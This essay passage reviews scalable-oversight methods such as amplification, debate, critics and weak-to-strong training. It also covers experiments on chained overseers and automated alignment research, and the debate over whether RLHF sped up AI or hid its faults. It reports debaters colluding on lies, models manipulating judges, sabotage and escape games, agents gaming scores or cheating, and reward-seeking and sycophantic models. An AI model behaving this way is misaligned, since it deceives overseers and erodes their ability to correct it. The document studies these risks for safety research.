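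Leike and colleagues describe this as amplification with a reward model in place of imitation. Unlike a model trained to imitate, a model trained on reward can find answers that the person and the assistants would never have produced themselves, as long as they can recognize a good one.

The method assumes that judging work is easier than doing it. Leike and colleagues point out that this can fail for yes-or-no questions. A review consisting only of "the recommendation is sound" is about as hard to check as it is to write, but if the model also has to explain its verdict, the rater can examine the explanation. In 2022, OpenAI named this approach as its main direction.

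### How assisted approval was supposed to approximate reflection

RLHF's successors were meant to bring its raters closer to the unhurried, well-assisted overseer that Christiano imagined in 2014. According to the paper, if amplification goes well, the trained model approximates "an exponentially large team of copies" of the person.

Suppose each person on the team spends fifteen minutes on a question and can hand five smaller questions to others. With four levels of delegation, 781 people spend a total of about 195 hours, or nearly five working weeks. The model would learn to give the resulting verdict in seconds.

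Christiano and colleagues explicitly offered amplification as an alternative to inferring what people "would" prefer without their cognitive limits. That inference runs into the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann identified. Amplification avoids that problem by giving people help and recording what they conclude.

This would meet part of Yudkowsky's definition of idealized values, since the assisted person knows more and has, in effect, thought for longer. It would do less to meet the other parts, in which people become more who they wish they were and grow up farther together. 195 hours of work split into fifteen-minute pieces also may not equal five weeks of one person's thought, because nobody on the team reads the whole tram report or thinks about the question for a month, and some changes of mind about values may require that.

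The hope that these methods would lead back to idealized values was mainly Christiano's. Leike and colleagues instead wanted agents that follow a user's intentions, and set aside the question of whose preferences should count. OpenAI's stated goal in 2022 was an AI aligned well enough to help with the rest of alignment research.

### Could errors build up from one level to the next?

An assistant that makes mistakes will mislead the person who relies on it, and the next model will learn from that person's verdicts. Leike and colleagues called it an important open question whether such errors accumulate. In the table, which continues the example above, each contributor has an independent 1 percent chance of making a mistake, and a single mistake spoils the verdict. In the last column, three contributors do each piece of work and the majority decides.

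| Levels of delegation | Pieces of work | Thinking time | Chance of a correct verdict | Chance with majority votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1.5 hours | 94% | 99.8% |
| 2 | 31 | 8 hours | 73% | 99% |
| 3 | 156 | 39 hours | 21% | 95% |
| 4 | 781 | 195 hours | 0.04% | 79% |

The fourth column is too pessimistic, because a person would notice some of the bad answers and many mistakes wouldn't matter. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, as raters who believe the same myth do, so the last column is too optimistic.

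Leike and colleagues suggested using varied groups of assistants and training some of them to look for mistakes. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version of amplification in which the person and the copies also inspect the model itself each time its training target changes. None of the 2018 papers proved that such checks would keep errors from growing, but if they did, people could use each model to confirm that the next was sound, much as a proof by induction goes from each number to the next.

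Some errors come from questions nobody thinks to ask. If the person checking the tram report never asks about flooding, no assistant will look into it, and a model that designs tram networks could later save money by ignoring flood risk. Leike and colleagues proposed having one agent list the questions and another point out what is missing. Training on ratings may also have given assistants the raters' preference for confident or agreeable answers, which they could pass on to every later model. OpenAI conceded in 2022 that AI assistance could amplify even subtle biases in the assistant.

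### Could the models still manipulate the judge?

Unlike ordinary RLHF, debate rewards one model for exposing the other's deceptions. But it also trains both models to be convincing. Irving and colleagues admitted that this "sounds dangerous", and found that their attempts to fix it made things worse. For example, if developers rewarded both models whenever both seemed honest, they could cooperate on a consistent lie.

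"AI safety via debate" gives three replies to the concern that debate could teach models to deceive. Both models may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. The statements are short, so a model would probably need many of them to manipulate a judge, and its opponent could win by pointing out the attempt. An AI trained by ordinary reinforcement learning can also learn to fool its reward function.

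These replies assume that the judge will listen to the objection. People tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, and Irving and colleagues wondered whether a debate could correct a judge's mistaken moral feeling. They suggested selecting better judges, training them, and finding out which questions they can't judge reliably. Until someone does these things, debate protects better against mistakes about the tram line's costs than against mistakes about how the city should weigh its poorest residents' interests.

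The judge may also be unable to follow the argument. In a 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, Christiano imagined an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with physics that nobody understands. People can approve the design without understanding it, or refuse and permanently give up many things that AI could do. Amplification is supposed to prevent this by having a person oversee training with the help of several copies of the current model, so that together they are always smarter than the model they are training. By the end, though, the copies do nearly all the overseeing.

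### Would the assisted person be any wiser?

Even if the errors stay small and nobody manipulates the judge, five weeks' worth of assisted thinking might leave a person better informed but no wiser. Christiano himself raised a version of this worry in a 2021 interview with the AI researcher Daniel Filan. He said that humanity is on a "deliberative trajectory", gradually working out what it wants and how people should live together, and that AI could push it in a bad direction by doing much of the thinking. People on a bad path would be content with it, and nobody outside would be there to tell them that it was bad. If worlds with and without AI reached different views about what is good, he said, he wouldn't know which to trust.

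Bob, who comes to love the conspiracy videos his AI system shows him, is a small example of the same problem. More assistance doesn't obviously help, because the assistants may have changed him. Christiano treats this as a separate risk from misalignment, which he defines as an AI not trying to do what people want. Amplification could therefore succeed completely and people could still end up with values they would once have rejected. He also told 80,000 Hours that saying how an AI much smarter than people should behave is a philosophical problem.

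### Christiano's reply about timing

Christiano's general answer to the pessimists, written in 2023, is that almost all the arguments against this approach "kick in after human level", and that nobody knows how far after. By then AI might already have transformed society, including alignment research. He considered debate and recursive reward modeling plausible for mildly superhuman systems, but didn't claim they would work for arbitrarily intelligent ones. He also accepted that if the whole approach can't work, this would be a strong argument against RLHF, because most of its benefits would be illusory.

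Better judgments also don't guarantee that a model will aim at what the judges intend. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) treats this as a separate challenge for recursive reward modeling, and solving it depends on tools for looking inside models. Christiano thought it was an open question whether models would hide hostile aims despite simple countermeasures. He found this plausible given existing arguments, but he could not justify putting the chance at 90 percent instead of 50.

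His point about timing is reasonable for the more advanced methods, but it is a weaker defense of unaided ratings, which can fail well below human level. A rater with fifteen minutes can't check even an ordinary consultant's review of a 500-page report. Assistants should be most useful in cases like this, where the rater lacks time more than ability and can verify any page the assistants point to. The reply also weakens in each field where models overtake the people who judge them, so developers have a reason to get the successors working before that happens.

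## Has scalable oversight taken over from human ratings?

Scalable oversight has not replaced human ratings. Experiments show that AI assistance can help people and weaker models judge work they couldn't judge alone, but the benefit depends heavily on the task and the judge. Developers have moved much of their training to rewards that a program can calculate and to ratings from AI judges. Those changes save human labor, but most don't make the judge better informed.

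### The first tests of debate, critics and weak supervisors

At first, debate worked best when the debaters knew something the judge didn't. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024), two language models argued about a story that only they could read. Human judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for people who had neither the story nor a debate. When weaker language models acted as judges, debate raised their accuracy from 48 to 76 percent.

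Part of that improvement probably came from debaters finding the right passage for the judge. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind also tested debate on mathematics, coding and logic problems, where the judge could see everything relevant. Debate did not consistently beat asking the judge for the answer there.

In *LLM Critics Help Find LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI used RLHF to train a version of GPT-4 to point out errors in ChatGPT's code. Reviewers preferred the model's critiques of naturally occurring errors to a person's 63 percent of the time. The critic also invented errors, though a person working with it invented fewer than it did alone. Using a trained critic to help people judge code is close to the first stage of recursive reward modeling. OpenAI announced at the time that it was starting to add such critics to its rating process.

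OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns and colleagues, 2023) left the judge weak and tested whether a stronger model could learn to do better than the judge's labels. A small model played the part of the human rater. The measure was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (S_weak − W) / (S_true − W)

W is the weak model's score. S_weak is the strong model's score after training on the weak model's labels, and S_true is its score after training on correct labels. If W is 60, S_weak is 72 and S_true is 80, the strong model has recovered 12 of the 20 points between W and S_true, so its PGR is 0.6.

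GPT-4, trained on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, came close to GPT-3.5's performance on language tasks. This required a training method that reinforced its own confident answers. Results were much worse for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to RLHF. When a strong model outperforms its supervisor, it hasn't copied all the supervisor's mistakes. But a small model's mistakes may be easier to avoid copying than people's, because GPT-4 learned to predict human errors from text that people wrote.

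### When does a critic help the judge?

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, investigated why debate helps in some settings and not in others. One copy of a model solved a programming or logic problem and defended its solution. In the debate version, a second copy agreed or disagreed with the first. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right, and the researchers checked its verdict automatically. They scored the judge using macro-F1, which averages how well it identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones.

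| Task | Solver and critic | Judge | Gain from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 points |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 points |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 15.7 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 points (could be chance) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points (could be chance) |

The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of summarizing them. In the two pairings that didn't benefit, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked solutions far less often once a critic was added. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and the three that benefited were also the most capable, so greater ability may explain some of the difference.

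Where debate helped, it did so mainly by reducing the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted, which fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. This matters for training because accepting a wrong solution rewards the model for bad work. Later rounds of argument produced no measurable improvement over the first critique. A developer could therefore get most of this benefit from the first critique alone, although the experiment didn't test what later rounds would contribute if debate were used to train the models.

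Human judges may gain more from debate than AI judges do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for five experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments. About half the participants started with a false general belief about the topic, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims in three short turns each, and participants' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. When a single model argued for one answer, a setup meant to resemble RLHF, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change that could be due to chance.

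The gain is statistically significant, but participants in the debate experiment finished only about 8 points above the 50 percent expected from guessing between two claims, and they had started well below it. Some of the improvement may come from people who lost confidence in a false belief and then guessed. A weighted vote among several people did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8 to 65.3 percent.

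The AI judges gave mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, though that fall could be chance. These judges already knew most of the answers, so they had less to learn from debate. Carro and colleagues also found a problem for the hope that lies are harder to defend than to refute. In panels of similar judges, outnumbered members gave up right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. The pattern reversed in more diverse panels.

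### What happens as the gap in ability grows?

The plan in 2018 was for each trusted model to help oversee a slightly stronger one. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often such a chain would work. They set models against each other in games where a guard tries to catch or resist an opponent, and gave each model separate Elo ratings for the two roles. The chance that the guard wins is

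P = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_opponent − E_guard) / 400))

so an opponent rated 400 points higher wins ten games in eleven. The researchers then measured how the ratings in each game changed with a model's general ability, for which they used its Chatbot Arena rating. From this they calculated the best chance of success for a chain of overseers when the final model is 400 points more able than the first guard.

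| Game | The guard's job | Chance that every step succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the true side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot deliberate sabotage in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a role-playing exercise | 9.4% |

Debate's lead over the other games is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who guesses in a single two-sided debate is right half the time. The trend is more encouraging, because on most of the question sets stronger judges did better and stronger debaters did not get better at misleading them. In the code game, general ability helped the saboteur more than the guard, mostly because stronger models wrote more backdoors that worked, though these were no harder to spot.

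A chain can do better than a single overseer because each step covers a smaller gap, but every step has to succeed. Suppose a game gives the guard a 400-point advantage over an equally able opponent, and a point of general ability adds a point to either side's rating. The formula then gives these chances of success:

| Total gap in ability | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
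| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 52% | 37% |
| 800 points | 9% | 25% | 33% | 27% |

A chain of two steps works best for the smaller gap and a chain of four for the larger one, but even the best chain fails more often as the gap widens. Leike and colleagues left open in 2018 whether errors would build up from one level to the next, and in this model they do. The estimates come from games with AI models from early 2025, and the debate figure assumes that the two debaters oppose each other. If they cooperated to deceive the judge, oversight would be less likely to succeed.

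### AI researchers that beat people, and AI judges that don't

OpenAI said in 2022 that it aimed to build an AI aligned well enough to help with the rest of alignment research. Two projects from Anthropic's Fellows Program, both published in August 2026, give very different impressions of how close that goal is.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked AI agents to reduce ten failures in small open models, including sycophancy, deception and reward hacking. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, received a score and tried again. The score measured how far the method had closed the gap between the original model and a perfect result.

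The agents' best methods reduced all ten failures and also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the ten failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap, compared with 20 percent for the human researchers.

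The comparison gave the agents an advantage. The researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any scores and couldn't revise them. Each winning AI method was the best of about 150 attempts, so luck inflated its score. The trained models also got worse at following detailed instructions in all ten cases, by up to 12 points, though each drop was within the margin of error. Chen and colleagues therefore see the result as a reason to divide the work, with people choosing what to measure and refining the methods that agents find.

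*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) instead tested whether models could tell which research was worth doing. Ten safety researchers scored AI-written research proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, a researcher had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale and was strongly confident. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researcher's choice 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other researchers' scores. Almost all the other models scored close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best at general tasks for AI agents.

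| | Chen and colleagues | Baig and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task for the AI | Reduce ten alignment failures | Choose the better of two safety proposals |
| Standard of success | Scores on benchmarks | Agreement with experienced researchers |
| Feedback during the work | A score after every attempt | None |
| AI result | Beat the best human idea on all seven failures compared | 60% for the best model, close to chance for almost all the others |
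| Human result | Closed less of the gap on all seven | An estimated 77% |

With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so small differences between models mean little. Success is also measured against human preferences. Before discussion, the researchers agreed with colleagues on 53 percent of choices, barely better than chance. Overall agreement was no higher after discussion, at 49 percent, according to the figures in Baig and colleagues' paper. It rose only for judgments in which the researchers were strongly confident, where it reached 68 percent. A commenter on *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal.

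Models also made mistakes that have little to do with research judgment. Changing the order of two proposals moved a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. When both proposals answered the same question, models gave too much weight to how well each one answered it, and removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on a small set of such pairs. The models tested were therefore unreliable at this task, but their low scores may understate what better prompting could achieve.

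### Why success depends on checking the result

An agent that can check its work can succeed even if most of its ideas are wrong. Suppose only 2 percent of the methods it proposes work. If it tries 150, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one works, and a reliable test will identify it. Now suppose the test wrongly passes 20 percent of the bad methods. On average, 3 good methods and about 29 bad ones pass, so fewer than one in ten of the methods that pass work, and trying more methods doesn't improve that proportion.

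*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) found that models can have good research judgment when they can see the results of their experiments. The benchmark gives a model a fixed AI research problem and has it design experiments, which a separate coding agent carries out. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37. Seeing each result lets a model correct a bad hunch before it chooses the next experiment, but a model that has to rank two untried proposals has no results to learn from.

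AI agents have also improved weak-to-strong training, which is itself a method of oversight. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that their agents outperformed human researchers at improving it. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* gives a final performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.97 on a set of chat data, after 800 hours of agents' work that cost about $18,000. The researchers could calculate the PGR because they had the correct labels. Nobody has those labels for work that no person can judge, so nobody could tell a method with a PGR of 0.97 from one with a PGR of 0.2 on such work.

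*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated safety research could be dangerous even if no AI tries to sabotage it, because research agents share training data and methods and so tend to make the same mistakes. If five studies each have an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that a model is safe, all five will be wrong once in 100,000 cases. If they share one flawed assumption, all five could be wrong one time in ten, and a developer who treated them as independent would be far too confident that the model is safe.

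Measurable tasks have a milder form of the same problem. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects at Arcadia Impact in which agents often raised a score without achieving the task's purpose, and sometimes cheated. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 2.4 percent of their agents' attempts, and none of the methods they reported came from those attempts. In most of these cases, an agent had rerun the same method to get a higher score by chance.

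It is reasonable to hope that checkable research will help with the rest. *Can we safely automate alignment research* suggests using AI agents on measurable experiments to improve scalable oversight and the other methods people use to evaluate everything else. Weak-to-strong training is an example, provided that methods developed on problems with known answers still work when the answers are unknown.

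### What joined human ratings in current training

Developers now train models on mathematics and programming largely with automatic checks. A program compares the final answer with a known one or runs the code against tests, so no rater is needed. This has helped models match the best people at these tasks. Elasky and colleagues write that training still relies substantially on experts' labels, ratings from language models, or both in areas such as creative writing and experiment design, where a program can't check the result.

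With AI feedback, a model compares answers in place of a person. In Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), a model chose the less harmful of two answers according to written principles, while people still compared answers for helpfulness. AI judges have since taken over more of this work in some published training recipes. Meta trained its Llama 2 chat model on more than 1.4 million human comparisons in 2023, according to figures that Chen and colleagues cite. Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, used roughly 300,000 preference pairs, and its developers had GPT-4o supply most of the judgments.

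Human ratings haven't disappeared. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (2025) lists human feedback among its training techniques, along with written principles and training in character traits, and says that contractors help by choosing between outputs. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists three sources of reward: fixed rules, an AI judge that compares an answer with a reference answer, and a reward model trained on human preferences for requests that have no reference answer. Neither document reports how much of each method was used, and both are more than a year old, so they can't show how much of a current model's behavior comes from ratings.

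Elasky and colleagues note that attempts to make AI judges more reliable often bring human experts back in different roles, writing grading criteria and selecting data. Someone writing a criterion can think about it for days and consult others, which a rater with a few minutes can't do. This is a modest move toward considered judgment, but the criterion has to apply to conversations its writer never saw, and the developer usually chooses the writer.

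### Which of these is the promised next step?

Automatic checks remove the rater's mistakes where a program can recognize the right answer, but they don't help decide whether advice to a grieving person is kind or whether a city should build a tram line. They also don't ensure good motives, since the late version of o3 learned to follow its grader in this kind of training.

AI feedback mostly makes ratings cheaper and faster. If the AI judge is no better at detecting errors than the rater it replaces, and was itself trained on ratings, it can repeat the same mistakes on a larger scale. AI feedback becomes a form of scalable oversight only when it helps people catch errors they would otherwise miss. Written principles make the standard explicit, which helps answer the complaint that RLHF records the tastes of a few contractors. But a judge can still apply a good principle badly if it can't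 distinguish true answers from false ones.

Critics and debate are the promised next step because they give the judge better grounds for its verdict. Weak-to-strong training shares their goal but relies on the student model to avoid copying a poor teacher's mistakes. The strongest evidence so far that debate can improve training as well as judging comes from 2026 experiments that Carro and colleagues summarize. Wells and colleagues raised debaters' accuracy in mathematics by training them with a weaker AI judge, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues found that training with debate reduced reward hacking compared with standard training on AI feedback.

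These experiments give some support to the 2018 plan, but neither the Anthropic nor the Alibaba document lists debate or amplification as a source of reward. The UK's AI Security Institute still calls for new methods to oversee work that people can't evaluate, and it is particularly concerned about AI systems that do AI research.

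## Did work on RLHF set alignment back?

Christiano and OpenAI both described RLHF as a first step, but companies kept using it for years while the next steps were still experimental. Some critics think RLHF did damage in the meantime by making language models good enough to sell, which sped up the race to build more powerful ones. They also say it hid the symptoms of misalignment and let people mistake agreeable behavior for a sign that alignment was solved.

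Christiano (2023) answered these charges in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, posted on the forum LessWrong two months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. He judged that the early work had done more good than harm, largely because more advanced methods build on it. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disputed Christiano's claims about speed in the comments.

### Did RLHF speed up the race?

A model that has only been pretrained is hard to sell as an assistant. Training it on human approval makes it better at following instructions and less likely to produce output that embarrasses the company. The resulting sales attract investment, which pays for more capable models, so researchers have less time to work out how to align them.

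Christiano agreed that RLHF makes AI more useful, but he thought it was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He wrote that training on good example answers worked nearly as well, and that developers could fix many obvious faults with cruder tricks. In a footnote he added much later, he made what he described as a wild guess that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI perhaps a few days closer.

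Habryka found the claim about the bottom line hard to understand so soon after ChatGPT's success, because he thought RLHF was almost the only thing separating ChatGPT from GPT-3. He compared ChatGPT's effect to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and credited RLHF with at least half of that effect. He also doubted that others would soon have done the same work, because GPT-3 was more than two years old and he knew of no other capabilities lab that had its own RLHF system except Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded.

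Christiano attributed ChatGPT's success to factors other than RLHF. OpenAI had trained it to talk to ordinary users instead of serving developers, and had made it much easier to access. Another commenter added that it was free. People also hadn't noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3, and ChatGPT made that improvement visible all at once. Christiano thought a version trained only on good example conversations would have had much the same effect.

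### What the GPT-3.5 models show

The two men relied on different comparisons. Habryka compared ChatGPT with GPT-3, and Christiano compared two models that OpenAI had released between them.

| Model | How OpenAI tuned it | Intended users |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | Fine-tuning on model outputs that human reviewers had rated highest | Developers |
| text-davinci-003 | Reinforcement learning against a reward model | Developers |
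| ChatGPT | A method similar to InstructGPT's, with added conversations | The public |

Christiano said that side-by-side tests of the first two models had found real but modest differences. This evidence is limited because text-davinci-002 had also learned from human ratings. The tests suggest that the reinforcement learning step added little, but they don't show how a model tuned without any ratings would compare. Commenters also pointed out that the two models may have had different pretraining data.

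A bigger problem with Habryka's comparison is that RLHF was far from the only change after GPT-3. Liam Fedus of OpenAI said in MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built from the people who made it* (2023) that his team had built ChatGPT from the same language model as InstructGPT, with similar tuning, and that the added conversations had "a big positive impact". OpenAI had released InstructGPT in January 2022 without pitching it to the public. These facts support Christiano's view that the chat format and the wider audience mattered a great deal, but they don't show that a chatbot tuned without ratings would have succeeded.

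Another commenter suggested that RLHF might improve good answers only slightly but prevent many more bad ones, and that companies care most about the bad ones when deciding whether to release a product. Habryka thought Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, confirmed this. Sydney appeared in February 2023 and soon became notorious for hostile replies. Habryka called it "economically unviable", relying on a guess by the writer Gwern that Microsoft had used supervised training instead of RLHF.

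The case is suggestive at best. Gwern was guessing about how Sydney was trained. A third commenter thought Microsoft had done the supervised training badly, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not. Sydney could also search the web, so users could plant pages for it to find.

Later evidence counts against Christiano's claim about the bottom line, at least if it is taken beyond early 2023, though he had also said that RLHF would matter more over time. In 2024, the current version of GPT-4 had an Elo rating about 100 points above the original's, which means people would prefer its answers about 64 percent of the time. John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that year that most of the gain came from post-training, which is everything done after pretraining, and compared its effect to having more computing power. Post-training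 includes much more than RLHF, and the ratings are based on people's votes, so we can't tell from the figure how much RLHF contributed.

### From $10 billion to a number of weeks

The apparent disagreement between Habryka and Christiano shrank once they compared their assumptions. Habryka put total investment in AI for 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, counting spending inside companies such as Google. By that definition, $10 billion is an increase of 2 to 5 percent, which Christiano said he could probably accept.

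They still disagreed about how much ChatGPT sped up the arrival of powerful AI. Christiano estimated that without ChatGPT's release, powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the new money was aimed more directly at powerful AI than most investment was, and because he saw some chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race. If RLHF accounts for half of ChatGPT's effect, Habryka's estimate implies that RLHF sped up powerful AI by four to eight weeks. This isn't directly comparable to Christiano's "few days", which was an estimate of one researcher's contribution, not of the effect of RLHF as a whole.

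Habryka worried even more about the number of companies involved, because he expected regulation to be much harder with both Microsoft and Google racing. A commenter replied that large companies often welcome rules that burden smaller rivals, and that a sudden run of impressive AI products could make the public want regulation.

ChatGPT's builders did not foresee any of this. According to a report quoted by Willison (2023), OpenAI employees bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT reached a million users in five days. This makes it harder to blame the researchers for not predicting the race, though it does not change how fast the race is.

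### Was scaling the real accelerant?

Christiano wrote that critics could make a stronger case for harm by pointing to the safety-minded people who helped to train large language models in the first place. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* says that members of its founding team led the effort to train GPT-3, partly because their research had shown that larger models improve predictably.

The two charges may be hard to separate. In a published conversation among Anthropic's co-founders, chief executive Dario Amodei recalled that RLHF was "the whole reason for scaling these models up", because the existing models weren't smart enough for it. If so, RLHF contributed to GPT-3's size as well as to ChatGPT's behavior, and Christiano's estimate of its effect may be too low.

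But Amodei's recollection doesn't establish that much. Another co-founder said the team also studied scaling to forecast AI progress, so that people would take safety seriously. Christiano noted that researchers at Google had invented the transformer, the network design behind these models, and that Alec Radford had begun pretraining it on text at OpenAI for reasons unrelated to alignment. OpenAI would probably have had large language models without RLHF, though nobody can say how large or how soon.

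### Would others have done it anyway?

Christiano's main defense was that someone else would have developed RLHF once it became commercially useful. One commenter replied that if others would have developed it anyway, his work achieved nothing, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm by making AI more capable.

Christiano replied that doing something earlier matters even if it would have happened anyway, and that a harmful side effect still has to be weighed against the benefits. That is a fair answer, but it means he can't use inevitability to dismiss the costs while still counting the benefits, since if RLHF came two years early, so did both.

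The evidence on whether something like ChatGPT was inevitable is mixed. Schulman had the background to build it without Christiano's help, but Habryka objected that Schulman was a poor example of an independent developer because he also cared about safety. Other companies' use of RLHF after 2022 isn't good evidence either, because they had seen ChatGPT succeed. TeamDay's *John Schulman* quotes him as saying that, "with full hindsight", a few people could have reached the level of GPT-3.5 in 2018 or 2019. If that is right, a workable method can go unused for years, and whoever demonstrates it may have more influence than Christiano allowed. But those few people would have needed to know in advance which ideas would work.

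Christiano also argued that delay gains less time than it seems to, because if people underestimate AI for longer, they will invest faster when they realize their mistake. He compared making AI less useful to slow its development with keeping taxes painful so that the public will oppose new ones.

Christiano put rough numbers on this in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano*, later in 2023. He guessed that if AI development slowed by a year, faster progress afterward might make up half to two-thirds of the delay, leaving four to six months. He said slower AI development would be good on balance and the attention ChatGPT brought was probably harmful overall, though he wasn't sure. He still thought alignment work reduced the risk of an AI takeover enough to justify the speed-up.

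He conceded another downside in the same interview. Making AI do what its operator wants is part of making it work at all, so doing so also helps an authoritarian government that would otherwise need many people's cooperation. He told Patel that he had expected someone to develop RLHF eventually and that his contribution was "mostly a case of acceleration".

### Did RLHF hide the problem?

The 2024 essay *RLHF is the worst possible thing done when facing the alignment problem* makes the harshest version of the charge. It predicts that AI systems will eventually fight one another without restraint, and that people won't be able to give feedback quickly enough or judge whether an attack on an enemy system will also hurt bystanders. Those problems would make RLHF useless, but the essay argues that it is also harmful because it speeds up AI, gives people false hope and hides the faults that alignment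 researchers need to see.

The essay concedes that its title may not be literally true, since someone else would probably have invented RLHF. Its argument depends heavily on the prediction that conflict will force AI systems to pursue some goal without limit. A commenter objected that people and states are already in conflict all over the world without pursuing goals this way, partly because others join together against anyone who tries. Another suggested that the real disagreement was about AI risk in general, and might disappear if both sides agreed on that. The essay offers little evidence about what RLHF has hidden.

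The argument that RLHF conceals faults doesn't depend on that prediction. RLHF removes behavior that looks bad to raters and leaves behavior that looks fine but isn't, so the faults that remain are the hardest to notice. Christiano accepted this but didn't think it stopped anyone from studying those faults. Researchers can still train models without RLHF, or train one with a deliberately weak overseer and have a stronger one check the results. He argued that RLHF makes realistic failures easier to produce, especially those in which a model misleads the people judging it.

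Much of the later research has worked this way. Researchers compared open models at different stages of training and found that most of their flattery was there before preference training. Wen and colleagues gave evaluators too little time and tested whether the model exploited this, although missing stories spoiled part of the experiment. In 2026, Anthropic's automated researchers reduced deception and sycophancy in small models, and their best method also held up in an audit with several turns of questioning.

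This success has two limits. First, researchers can compare a model before and after RLHF only if they have both versions, and outsiders rarely have both for the leading commercial models. The study of reward-seeking in o3, for example, needed OpenAI's cooperation. Second, that study found its clearest failures without help from human ratings.

Some critics thought that producing dangerous behavior on purpose was itself risky, and compared it to making viruses more infectious to study them. Christiano answered that a weak AI outwitting a weak overseer in a laboratory threatens nobody. He accepted that researchers need to weigh the risks of more dangerous experiments against the benefits, and thought outside oversight was reasonable because researchers tend to underestimate the dangers of their own work.

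### Did it give people a false sense of security?

At least one researcher has admitted to being misled. An earlier compendium of RLHF's problems, written in the months after ChatGPT's launch, lists 20, from jailbreaks to the cost of ratings. Before the list, it gives a "problem 0", which is that RLHF is confusing. Its author says that even junior alignment researchers, the author included, had thought RLHF was a fairly good solution to the problem of specifying what an AI should aim at.

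The compendium criticizes plain RLHF, as in ChatGPT, rather than RLHF as one component of a larger plan. It doesn't address whether research on RLHF did harm. It expects some of the problems to fade as models improve, and says that the last few affect every known technique. In one of its examples, OpenAI trained a model to write text with positive sentiment. The model learned to treat wedding parties as the most positive subject, and steered whatever it was writing toward one. It is much easier to place too much trust in a polite assistant that answers most questions well than in a model that fails this obviously.

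Christiano doubted that removing RLHF would have prevented this mistake. He expected developers with a badly behaved model to use RLHF as soon as they thought of it, or to patch the model in some cruder way. He thought the objection relied on an "unreasonably optimistic model" of how superficial problems push people to find deep solutions.

The GPT-4o episode of 2025 offers some evidence for both sides. OpenAI trusted good ratings and released a flattering model. This is the kind of false security critics describe, though it came more from users' ratings than from paid raters'. The company's first repairs were quick, as Christiano would have expected. But the failure also led it to plan tests for sycophancy, so a visible problem did prompt some longer-lasting work.

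### What evidence could settle

Part of the dispute is factual and could still be tested. OpenAI could tune one copy of the language model behind ChatGPT on good example conversations and another with RLHF, then let people use both. If users liked them about equally and neither produced many more embarrassing answers, Christiano would have been right about what RLHF added to the product. Researchers can also measure which faults RLHF removes and which it only makes harder to see, if companies give them the earlier versions of their models.

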